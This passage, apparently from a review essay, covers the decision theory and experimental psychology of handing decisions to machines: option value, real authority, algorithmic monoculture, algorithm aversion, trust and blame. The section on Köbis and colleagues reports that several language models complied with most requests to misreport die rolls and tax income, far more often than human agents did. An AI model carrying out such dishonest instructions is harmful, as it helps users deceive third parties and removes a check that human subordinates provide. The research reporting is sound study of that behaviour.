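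The rule is less extreme if the set contains a range of weights instead of every possibility. If advisers put the chance of the bad rate between 5 and 15 percent, the machine's worst expected error rate is 4.7 percent, and maxmin also favours the machine. If the range is 5 to 30 percent, the worst expected rate rises to 7.4 percent, and maxmin favours the person. Much of the dispute is therefore about who sets the range, which the axioms don't determine.

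All of these comparisons took the person's 5 percent error rate as known. Defenders of automation can reply that human error rates are often just as uncertain, and Knight considered human judgment the best example of uncertainty. A court cannot count unnecessary detentions, whether a judge or a machine made the decisions. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the person's true error rate is 25 percent rather than 5. The person's expected rate is then 7 percent and the worst case is 25, so the machine is the better choice under both rules. Maxmin favors whichever has the better worst case, which need not be the person. Knight did allow that one person's decisions, grouped together, show some regularity, and a long record of decisions by either a person or a machine may narrow the range of possible error rates.

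### The value of waiting

When harm is permanent, the timing of a decision matters as well as who makes it. The standard analysis is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which concerns whether to develop a piece of land. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but development can't be undone. If the owner will know more next year about what the land is worth developed or preserved, preserving it now has a value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

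The same problem arises with a program that deletes old archives to free storage. Suppose an archive is a duplicate with probability 0.95, in which case deleting it saves $10. Otherwise it is the only copy, and deleting it loses $150. Deleting now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 = $2 on average. Asking the owner and waiting a day for the answer costs $1, but the program then deletes only duplicates, which is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = $8.50 on average. If a backup made it possible to undo a wrong deletion for $5, deleting now would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = $9.25, more than asking first, even though the chance of error would still be 5 percent.

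Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general result. Someone who learns the truth before choosing gets the better option in every state of the world. Someone who chooses first gets only the option that is better on average. The value of waiting, before its cost, is

E[max] − max E

which can't be negative. For the archive it is 9.50 − 2 = $7.50, the most that an answer from the owner would be worth. None of this requires any dislike of risk, so it applies even to an organisation that cares only about averages. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reached the matching rule for business: commit to an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information that deferral would bring.

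If the owner recognised only half of the irreplaceable archives, asking would still be worth $4.75 in total, compared with $2 for deleting at once. Asking is better than deleting at once as long as the owner recognises more than about 13 percent of them. This threshold comes from the earlier formula for human review, with no spoiled outputs.

Waiting is useless if nothing will be learned. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the chance to gather new information as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone acts. A hospital that postpones a diagnostic system for a year may learn from other hospitals, but it won't learn how the system does on its own patients unless it tries the system on some of them. Waiting can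 also cause the loss it was supposed to avoid. A judge who postpones a decision on release, for example, keeps the defendant in jail.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

Waiting helps only if someone can use the time. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, a manager and a subordinate consider several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. The manager learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed manager picks the best project for the firm. An uninformed manager approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing without information might turn out worse. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1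 − E)e.

If the manager is informed about 20 percent of projects and the subordinate about 90 percent, the subordinate in effect decides 72 percent of the time, although the manager could overrule every proposal. If a heavier workload cuts the manager's share to 5 percent, the figure rises to 86 percent, even though no rules or rights have changed. Urgency also leads the subordinate to decide more often, because each day of checking means a day of lost profit, so the manager gives a short-lived product only a cursory look. AI agents can gain real authority in the same way when experts keep the right to decide but the agent in effect makes the choice.

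In the model, a manager checks a subordinate's work more when the stakes are higher, and less when the subordinate is competent and shares the manager's goals. By the same logic, checking a machine less is complacent only if the manager misjudges its competence or how closely its objective matches the organisation's.

Two features of the model fit machines badly. One benefit of delegation in the model is that subordinates investigate harder when nobody can overrule them. Software doesn't need that motivation, so the benefits of giving it the final word are speed and saved labour. The model also assumes that an uninformed manager does better by approving a proposal than by doing nothing. With the archives, that is true at a loss of $150, where approving blindly is worth $2. Once the loss passes $190, a manager who can't check should refuse. Approving proposals unchecked can therefore be reasonable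 for routine work but a mistake when the stakes are higher, even at the same error rate.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts first and the manager can reverse the action at a cost. The manager will reverse an action only if its harm exceeds that cost. So the right to step in afterwards is worth less the harder an action is to undo, and it is worth nothing once the archive is gone.

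### Many decisions that fail together

When an organisation replaces many people with one system, their separate mistakes may become a single shared one. If 1,000 decisions each have an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, they will average 20 errors and nearly always produce between 10 and 30. The chance of more than 40 is below one in 10,000. If the decisions instead all go right or all go wrong together, with the same 2 percent chance of going wrong, the average is still 20, but there is a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 are wrong and otherwise there are no errors.

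If each error does the same harm, the expected loss is the same whether decisions are independent or linked, so the difference doesn't matter to anyone who goes by averages. It does matter when there are more errors than staff can repair. Suppose staff can correct the first 100 errors, at a loss of 1 each, and any further errors are permanent, at a loss of 10 each. The independent decisions lose about 20. The linked ones lose 9,100 if they fail, or 182 on average. Sharing a system has made some of the harm irreversible, even though each decision is as reliable as before.

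A shared system can harm individuals even when the total number of errors stays the same. If five lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of creditworthy applicants, and their errors are independent, all five will reject one creditworthy applicant in 100,000. If the lenders share a scoring system, all five will reject one in ten.

Economists and computer scientists call widespread dependence on one algorithm algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or buy a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's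 second choice, whereas it could often have hired its own evaluators' first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms will choose to use, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

In a small example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. Human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59 percent of the time. Errors in both cases follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. If both firms use their own evaluators, each can expect a hire worth 6.21. If only one switches to the algorithm, it can expect 6.36 and its rival 6.15. The rival then does better by switching too, but this leaves both firms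 with 6.17, less than if neither had switched.

The loss in the example is under 1 percent, and it disappears if the algorithm finds the best candidate 61 percent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there seemed to pose no grave risk to overall welfare, but it left open whether this holds for models like Kleinberg and Raghavan's. Simultaneous failures are a stronger reason than slightly worse hiring to worry about shared systems in high-stakes work.

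Buying from several suppliers may not prevent such failures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Much of that correlation could arise without any similarity between the models, because each error was the forecast minus the outcome and all three models faced the same outcomes. For events that happen half the time, two forecasters who guessed randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, would have errors with a correlation of 0.8. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that estimated excess agreement can virtually disappear when the analyst picks a different baseline for independence.

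It is more informative to measure whether two models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict for that pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found models from different providers do. A hospital that wants one model to check another should therefore test how often both fail on the same cases, rather than assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

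### How the changes compound

High-stakes decisions are usually rare, so they provide little evidence about error rates. After n independent decisions without a mistake, error rates up to about 3/n are still plausible at the 95 percent confidence level. Thirty flawless decisions are therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flawless decisions, and someone has to be able to tell whether each one was a mistake. Gathering that much evidence can take a few minutes for a spam filter, but it takes a century for a system that makes 30 decisions a year.

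The evidence is weaker still if a system's decisions tend to fail together. If decisions were independent and had a 2 percent error rate, 1,000 in a row without an error would be all but impossible, so a clean record would show that the true rate was lower. If all 1,000 decisions succeeded or failed together, the same error rate would produce a clean record 98 times in 100, so the record would be closer to one test than to 1,000. Fifty judges with unknown error rates will probably include some good and some bad, whereas a single tool's unknown rate applies to every defendant.

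When a system makes decisions quickly, managers can't afford to wait for errors to appear before they intervene. If an error takes an hour to come to light, a clerk who handles six cases an hour will have made six more decisions by then, while a system that handles 1,000 a minute will have made 60,000. The manager still has the formal right to stop the system, but most of the decisions may already have been made.

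Suppose the archive program has 1,000 archives to delete, and checking an archive with its owner now costs $4. The program's error rate is probably 2 percent, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it is 20 percent. One option is a pilot in which people check the first 50 archives. Those checks will almost always show which rate is correct, and if it is 2 percent, the program can continue unchecked.

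| Plan | Value if the error rate is 2% | Value if it is 20% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all 1,000 unchecked | $6,800 | −$22,000 | $3,920 |
| Check every archive | $5,800 | $4,000 | $5,620 |
| Check 50, then decide | $6,750 | $4,000 | $6,475 |

The pilot has the best expected value. Under maxmin, the pilot and full checking tie at $4,000, and neither rule selects unchecked deletion. The choice between the rules matters less here than it did for the person and the machine, because the operator can find out the error rate before most of the harm can happen. But the pilot works only if the first 50 archives resemble the rest and the program waits for the result before continuing. If the program would finish all 1,000 before anyone read the first reply, only the first two plans would remain, and checking every archive would be better under either rule.

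## Experiments on whether people hand decisions over

Experiments test whether people hand a decision to a machine when decision theory implies they would gain by it. In the standard design, a participant can make a decision, such as a forecast or the choice of a job candidate, or give it to another person or a machine, and is paid according to the result. Suppose each correct forecast earns $1, and a participant who gets six in ten right learns that a machine gets eight. Making ten forecasts without the machine costs that participant $2 on average, so anyone who does so either doubts the machine or values something besides the money. To find out which, experimenters randomly assign people to different versions of the experiment, such as one where the delegate is a person instead of a machine, and compare how many delegate in each.

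### What became of algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm aversion*. Their participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. That reluctance was a response to errors participants had seen, whereas later researchers reported reluctance in moral and medical decisions for other reasons. Some reviewers nonetheless took the results together as proof that people reject decisions simply because a machine made them.

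Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, dispute that broader claim. They point out that some experimenters told participants little about the algorithm's accuracy, or less than about the human's, which gave participants a sensible reason to prefer the human. In three experiments with 841 participants in total, they asked people to compare human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic choices, varying how good the results would be and how much say the participant would keep. Both affected people's choices, to a degree that depended on the setting, and there was little sign that people rated an algorithm lower merely because it was an algorithm. Dietvorst and the same colleagues had already reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

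A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants also suggests that the aversion to AI is conditional. MIT Sloan (2025) reports that two factors together predicted whether people chose AI or a human: how capable the AI seemed and whether the task called for treating someone as an individual.

People don't always abandon an algorithm after a bad result. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises an experiment on lotteries in which most people delegated from the start to an algorithm that maximised the expected payoff. Fewer delegated to one that tried to choose as they would have. After a payoff of zero, people were more likely to abandon the algorithm that imitated them, but not the one that maximised the expected payoff. This is a milder test than watching a forecaster fail, because a good bet can lose without anyone having made a mistake.

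### Oneself, another person or a machine

How averse people seem to AI depends a good deal on whether the alternative is deciding themselves or delegating to another person. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, that measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. If the experiments had included only the AI, this would have looked like distrust of algorithms, but participants were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf therefore conclude that much of the reluctance may be a wish to decide for oneself.

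Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, also found in three studies that people preferred to delegate to AI rather than to a human. The preference was strongest when the decision involved losses. They explain it using research on how much people value control and on social risk, which is the risk of depending on what another person chooses to do. Explaining how the delegate reached its decisions made people more willing to delegate to a human but not to AI.

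Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) report in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* that participants strongly preferred human to AI assistance when good performance earned them money, even when the AI had outperformed the human. When poor performance took money from a sum participants already held, they delegated to humans and AI at similar rates. The result held across tasks of differing complexity and payments of different sizes. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute the difference to people paying closer attention when they might lose something.

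Candrian and Scherer disagree with Bockstedt and Buckman about which delegate people prefer, but both pairs found that the prospect of losses shifted choices towards AI. A laboratory experiment in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (2024) had the opposite result, with loss aversion adding to algorithm aversion. Describing a task in terms of losses therefore does not reliably make people accept a machine.

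In the largest of these studies, *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 participants across two online experiments to make a moral decision between two real donations. If a participant did nothing, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child. If the participant intervened, $7 would instead buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both charities work against conditions that kill young children. The researchers carried out one decision in ten and told participants so, and the choice did not affect participants' pay.

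Each participant could hand over the choice instead of making it, and would then never learn the outcome. One group could delegate to another participant, whose own choice would then apply. The other group could delegate to an AI, which the researchers did not describe further. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it had no special insight into charities.

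In the first experiment, with 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17 percent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75 percent when it was a person. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, the rates were 27.8 percent for an AI and 18.3 percent for a person. This gap did not differ significantly between the two countries, or by age, gender or ethnicity.

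Hüholt and Szech expected people to delegate more when choosing which donation to destroy than when choosing which to make. Delegation to AI was similar in both cases, at 17.7 percent for making a donation and 16.2 percent for destroying one. Delegation to people was higher for destroying a donation, at 9.0 percent compared with 4.5 percent for making one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

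Most participants in every group decided for themselves. In the second experiment, about 72 percent of those who could have used the AI kept the decision. This could be called aversion if the AI is compared with the participants themselves, or a preference for AI if it is compared with the human delegate. The two descriptions are compatible, and many of the field's apparent contradictions come from setting one kind of comparison against the other. Bockstedt and Buckman also compared a machine with a person, so this does not explain their disagreement with the other researchers, which probably depends on the task and on what participants knew about each delegate.

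The human delegate in the donation experiments was a stranger with no relevant expertise, whereas a patient or defendant usually chooses between a machine and a professional. People may also judge delegation differently when someone else has the power to decide about them. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* reports an experiment in which 64 percent of participants chose an algorithm over a person to determine how much they earned, yet people were happier with the decisions humans made.

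People can also use AI without handing over the whole decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three rounds of a three-player bargaining game in which the same AI model could advise them on their moves, coach them or bargain on their behalf. Participants preferred the adviser, which left them more control, although groups earned most on average when the AI could bargain for them. Much like Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants, they gave up some money to stay in charge.

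### How trust forms and carries over

People's trust in automation changes with use, so a single choice about delegation captures it at only one moment. Lee and Moray (1994), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could control by hand or leave to the automation. In general, operators used the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise ran the plant by hand. If reliance depends on this balance, two people who trust a machine equally will rely on it differently when one is more confident in their own skill. This may be one reason trust ratings alone predict reliance poorly.

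*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment on delegating to a simulated AI assistant. The 240 participants did three tasks in random order: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In each task's ten rounds, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. They also estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time and rated their confidence in themselves. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures.

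People delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate and less when they were more confident in themselves. In the model that includes both factors, believing the AI to be 10 percentage points more accurate raised the odds of delegating by about 21 percent, while 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14 percent. These effects are close in size, although Biswas and colleagues describe belief about the AI as the stronger influence. A person who gained 10 points on both measures would delegate about as often as before, as Lee and Moray's account would predict.

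Biswas and colleagues found that participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at roughly half the rate probability theory prescribes. Someone who puts the AI's accuracy at 50 percent, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, should move to about 54.5 percent after a correct one. At the measured rate, they would move only to about 52.4 percent. This seems to contradict the original account of algorithm aversion, in which people overreact to mistakes. But the measured rate pools responses to the AI's successes and failures, so participants could still have reacted more strongly to failures.

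Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over from one task to the next, even though the tasks were unrelated. For every 10 percentage points of accuracy a participant credited to the AI at the end of one task, their first estimate on the next was about 3 points higher. People who were generally inclined to trust automation also started with higher estimates, as did people who knew more about AI.

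This carry-over can be reasonable, because a system's record on one task is some evidence of how carefully its makers built it. Biswas and colleagues call it irrational because they think a sensible person would start afresh with each unrelated task, but that standard is too strict. In their experiment, the evidence happened to be misleading. Part of the pattern could also come from people who rate everything highly. But that tendency can't explain why the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted people's next estimate when the analysis left out their stated beliefs.

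The result suggests how routine automation could lead people to delegate more serious decisions. When an assistant reliably sorts email and books trains, the user gets hundreds of quick confirmations that it works. If the user then asks it about a drug interaction or a pension transfer, some of the confidence built on those tasks may carry over, and there may be no prompt feedback to correct it. The experiment did not test this, since all three tasks were everyday ones, participants saw the right answer every time, and nobody made a decision with serious consequences.

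### Cheating through a machine

Handing over a decision also changes what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants roll a die in private ten times and report each result. For each roll, participants earned the number they reported in cents. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average and ten reported sixes would earn 60, so full cheating was worth about 25 cents.

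In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule stating which number to report for each roll. Others picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on: an honest set, one with occasional cheating, or one with only sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

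| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose the training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The less explicitly people had to ask for false reports, the more of them did so. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people find it hard to think of themselves as honest after writing "if I roll a one, report a six", but easier after turning a dial towards profit and letting the machine produce the false report. The honesty figure depends on how the researchers classify settings that may not be clear requests for a lie, such as moving the dial one notch, but their main findings held when they analysed the reported numbers instead.

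In a second study, 801 people went through the same conditions, except that those with access to a machine could choose whether to use it. Honesty rates among those who delegated were almost the same as before, so the drop in honesty also occurred when people chose to delegate. The vaguer formats, which let people cheat without explicitly asking for it, changed what people asked of the machine but didn't lead more of them to delegate, as Köbis and colleagues had predicted they would. About half of the participants delegated with each format.

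The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a large language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, which counts against the idea that people lose their scruples as soon as a machine is involved. The format of the instructions made a larger difference than whether the agent was a human or a machine.

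Human and machine agents differed far more in how they responded to instructions. Both nearly always followed honest ones. When told to cheat fully, many human agents reported the rolls honestly, even though they gave up a bonus. According to a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, GPT-4 complied with 93 percent of such requests and people with about 40 percent. In a game about reporting income for tax, 61 percent of machine agents complied with fully dishonest requests, compared with 26 percent of people. The difference remained when each kind of agent received the instructions meant for the other, so the wording didn't cause it.

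GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. When Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the models' instructions, an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own message, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Such a ban is hard to use widely because someone has to foresee each form of cheating and write a rule against it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may comply at different rates. Still, a manager who relies on subordinates to refuse improper orders loses that check by replacing them with software that doesn't refuse.

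Delegation can also make people more cooperative. VUB's *How artificial delegates can help us act more socially* describes an experiment in which people who left their choices to artificial agents contributed more to a collective good, although their groups did not necessarily do better. Distance from the act made lying easier in the die-roll task, but in a group problem it may help people set aside their irritation with others who contribute little. The die-roll task had 25 cents at stake, so it does not show how people would act if a lie could earn them a fortune or send them to prison.

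### Responsibility and blame

People may also delegate to avoid feeling responsible. Hüholt and Szech tested this in their second experiment by telling some participants that the donation was hypothetical. The share who delegated to the AI was 29.7 percent when the donation was real and 25.9 percent when it was hypothetical. For human delegates, the share was 15.9 percent when the donation was real and 20.7 percent when it was hypothetical. Delegation to the AI was therefore about 13 percent lower in the hypothetical case. The paper describes it as 40 percent less likely, but that figure comes from a ratio of odds that also includes the opposite change for human delegates.

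If real responsibility drives people to delegate, it should also have made them more willing to use a human delegate. Hüholt and Szech predicted that people would delegate more overall when the donation was real, but found no such increase. They argue that handing a moral choice to a stranger is hard to justify because one person's moral judgment seems as good as another's, whereas people can excuse handing it to an AI of unknown ability by telling themselves that it will choose better.

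Participants' beliefs fit this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so existing opinions about AI are unlikely to explain the difference between the real and hypothetical ratings, though it is only 0.18 points.

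In the first experiment, 44 percent of the people who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19 percent wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among the few who delegated to a person, 4 percent gave better decisions as their reason and 44 percent gave handing over responsibility. In both experiments, people who found the choice very difficult were more than twice as likely to delegate as those who found it very easy.

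In an experiment by Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), participants decided how much to transfer. Those who generally cared more about others, and so had more to lose morally by breaking a norm, were more likely to involve an AI. So were those who held the AI more responsible for the transfer. Conscience may therefore lead people to delegate, which would be a problem for institutions that keep a person in the process so that someone conscientious has the final say.

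When someone leaves a decision to an algorithm, other people may still hold that person responsible. *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) describes an experiment in which one participant entrusted a risky investment to another, the agent, who could make the decision or leave it to an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalised the agent, in some cases after learning how the investment had turned out. The outcome heavily influenced these judgments, whether the agent or the algorithm had decided. Agents used the algorithm just as often when they would be judged after the outcome was known, so they did not appear to use it to avoid blame.

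By contrast, Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who had delegated a task that went badly received less punishment if the delegate was a machine than if it was a human. This is compatible with Ismagilova and Ploner's experiment, which compared an algorithm with the agent's own decision rather than with a human delegate.

Advice that the decision-maker is free to ignore seems to offer even less protection. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), observers held selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, but punished them equally in both cases.

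Delegating can have drawbacks besides blame. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* describes a lending game in which borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision to lend, and less likely still when the delegate was an algorithm. Borrowers explained this by saying that the lender had put in little effort. Lenders were still more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person, even though the financial incentives were the same for both.

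### What people say they would delegate

Surveys can cover many more kinds of decision than laboratory experiments can, including some that would be unethical to stage. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each participant considered nine imagined uses of an AI agent, one for each of nine areas of life, drawn at random from 45 scenarios that ranged from finding recipes to suggesting a diagnosis.

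People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than professional work or matters of physical or mental health. They wanted more automation where they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the same task or expected to save money, and less where they feared losing the satisfaction of doing something themselves. Privacy concerns were not associated with how much automation people wanted after controlling for the other factors. In their own words, many described the agent doing much of the work while a person stayed involved or kept the final say. Each scenario had only about 58 respondents, so the comparison between areas of life is more reliable than any ranking of individual tasks.

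None of these people actually delegated a decision, and stated preferences can differ from choices with consequences. In the donation experiment, the share of people who delegated was higher for AI than for a person by 5 percentage points when the choice was hypothetical and by 14 points when it was real. The hypothetical choice therefore understated the preference for AI by more than half. Schaap and colleagues cite work by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict how they used the advice.

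When the donation was real, participants delegated more to the AI and less to people than they had said they would in the survey. Adjusting the survey answers in the same direction for both would therefore have made one of the estimates worse.

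## Experiments that raise the stakes

If people accept a machine's restaurant tips but reject its diagnoses, the reason may be the stakes or some other difference between food and medicine. To isolate the effect of the stakes, researchers have to change how much depends on a decision while keeping the task the same.

Decision theory implies that higher stakes shouldn't change whether people choose a machine or a person, but should make them check the machine's output more. If a machine succeeds 70 percent of the time and a person 60 percent, the machine is the better choice whether a failure costs $1 or $1 million. More checking makes sense because a check takes the same effort as before but may now prevent a larger loss. Whether people then reject more bad advice depends on whether they can recognise it.

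### Choosing an adviser

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, 2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business and to choose either a human expert or an algorithm to provide its service. Each student considered one of six services. The algorithm always had a 70 percent chance of success and the expert 60 percent. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the expert cost them 40 cents on average. Among students whose service could have grave consequences (driving passengers, reading MRI scans or evaluating criminal case files), 49.3 percent chose the expert, compared with 29.2 percent of those whose service was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather.

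The researchers had predicted the reverse because they expected people to think harder about grave decisions. But the services differ in more than their consequences. For example, computers have produced weather forecasts for decades, whereas few of the students had probably ridden in a driverless car. Filiz and colleagues reply that the result doesn't depend on how they grouped the services, since each extra point a student gave when rating a decision's gravity out of 10 lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points. But the students who gave high ratings tended to be the ones considering cars, scans and trials, so the ratings don't separate the effect of gravity from the effects of other differences between the services.

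Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, removed those differences by using a single scenario. They asked 150 students to imagine managing a large company that needed outside advice on a complex decision. The students could choose a management consultant who succeeded in 60 of 100 such cases or a computer program that succeeded in 70. Half read that the decision would barely affect profits, and the other half read that failure would cut profits dramatically and threaten the company's existence. The consultant was chosen by 13 of 75 students (17.3 percent) when the stakes were low and 23 of 75 (30.7 percent) when they were high.

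If the described consequences had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 5.6 percent of the time (p = 0.056), just above the usual 5 percent cut-off. The true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to an increase of about 27 percentage points. The result was clearer among the 99 business students, whose share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5 to 36.2 percent (p = 0.008). But the hypothesis concerned all the students, and the published figures imply that the share fell among the other 51, from 7 of 23 to 6 of 28. Business students may have found the story more vivid, but splitting a small sample can also produce such a contrast by chance.

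Students in both groups earned €1 for a successful decision, so choosing the consultant cost them 10 cents on average, whatever happened to the imaginary company. Filiz and colleagues kept the pay equal because each student saw only one version and would have had no other amount to compare it with. The experiment therefore tests whether a story about grave consequences changes people's choices when those consequences don't affect their pay.

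The program made failure less likely, so fear of failure can't justify choosing the consultant. Students may have doubted that the program's record would hold when a company's survival was at stake. The instructions may have encouraged this doubt by describing the consultant as highly respected and experienced, and the program only as specialised for such decisions. Some students may also have thought that a manager could more easily defend a failure after following a respected consultant. The wish for such protection can also lead people to use a tool. Canadian judges and lawyers reported using risk tools partly because the tools lowered their own professional risk.

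### Asking for advice and admitting ignorance

People who have access to an AI system must decide for each question whether to consult it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five online experiments on this choice, with 3,132 participants. They answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, and the researchers had chosen details that this model nearly always got wrong. In the first two experiments, which had no money at stake, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 and 3 percent.

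In the other three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, answering pays only if the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Participants in Study 2 read the rule once, at the start, while those in Study 3 saw a reminder with every question. Study 4 also had the reminders, but the AI's answer appeared automatically.

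| Share of questions | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Declined, Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Declined, Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Correct, Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Correct, Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice less often. The average number of requests across the six questions fell from 5.44 to 4.93 in Study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. People with money at stake also gave more correct answers when AI was available. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so the improvement there must have come from rejecting it more often.

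Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no evidence of this. In Study 3, stakes raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people with AI declined almost no questions when there were no stakes, so even with stakes they declined only 8 percent, compared with 41 percent for people without AI.

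In Study 3, people with AI and money at stake got 16 percent of the questions right and 76 percent wrong, which works out to an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, when money was at stake, participants rated their confidence at 73.5 on a scale from 0 to 100 with AI, compared with 37.7 without it.

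The paper argues that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that. Anyone used to better models had some reason to expect good advice, since three leading models the researchers tried often got all but the hardest question right. Answering made sense under the payment rule for anyone who thought the AI was right more than half the time. The experiments therefore show that a 10-cent penalty does little to correct a mistaken belief about an AI's accuracy, but not that people would ignore clear evidence of its errors.

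### Accepting wrong advice

In some tasks, people can work harder to find out whether advice is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had 114 people find the exits of difficult mazes while an AI suggested an answer. A correct answer earned 1 cent in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when more money was at stake.

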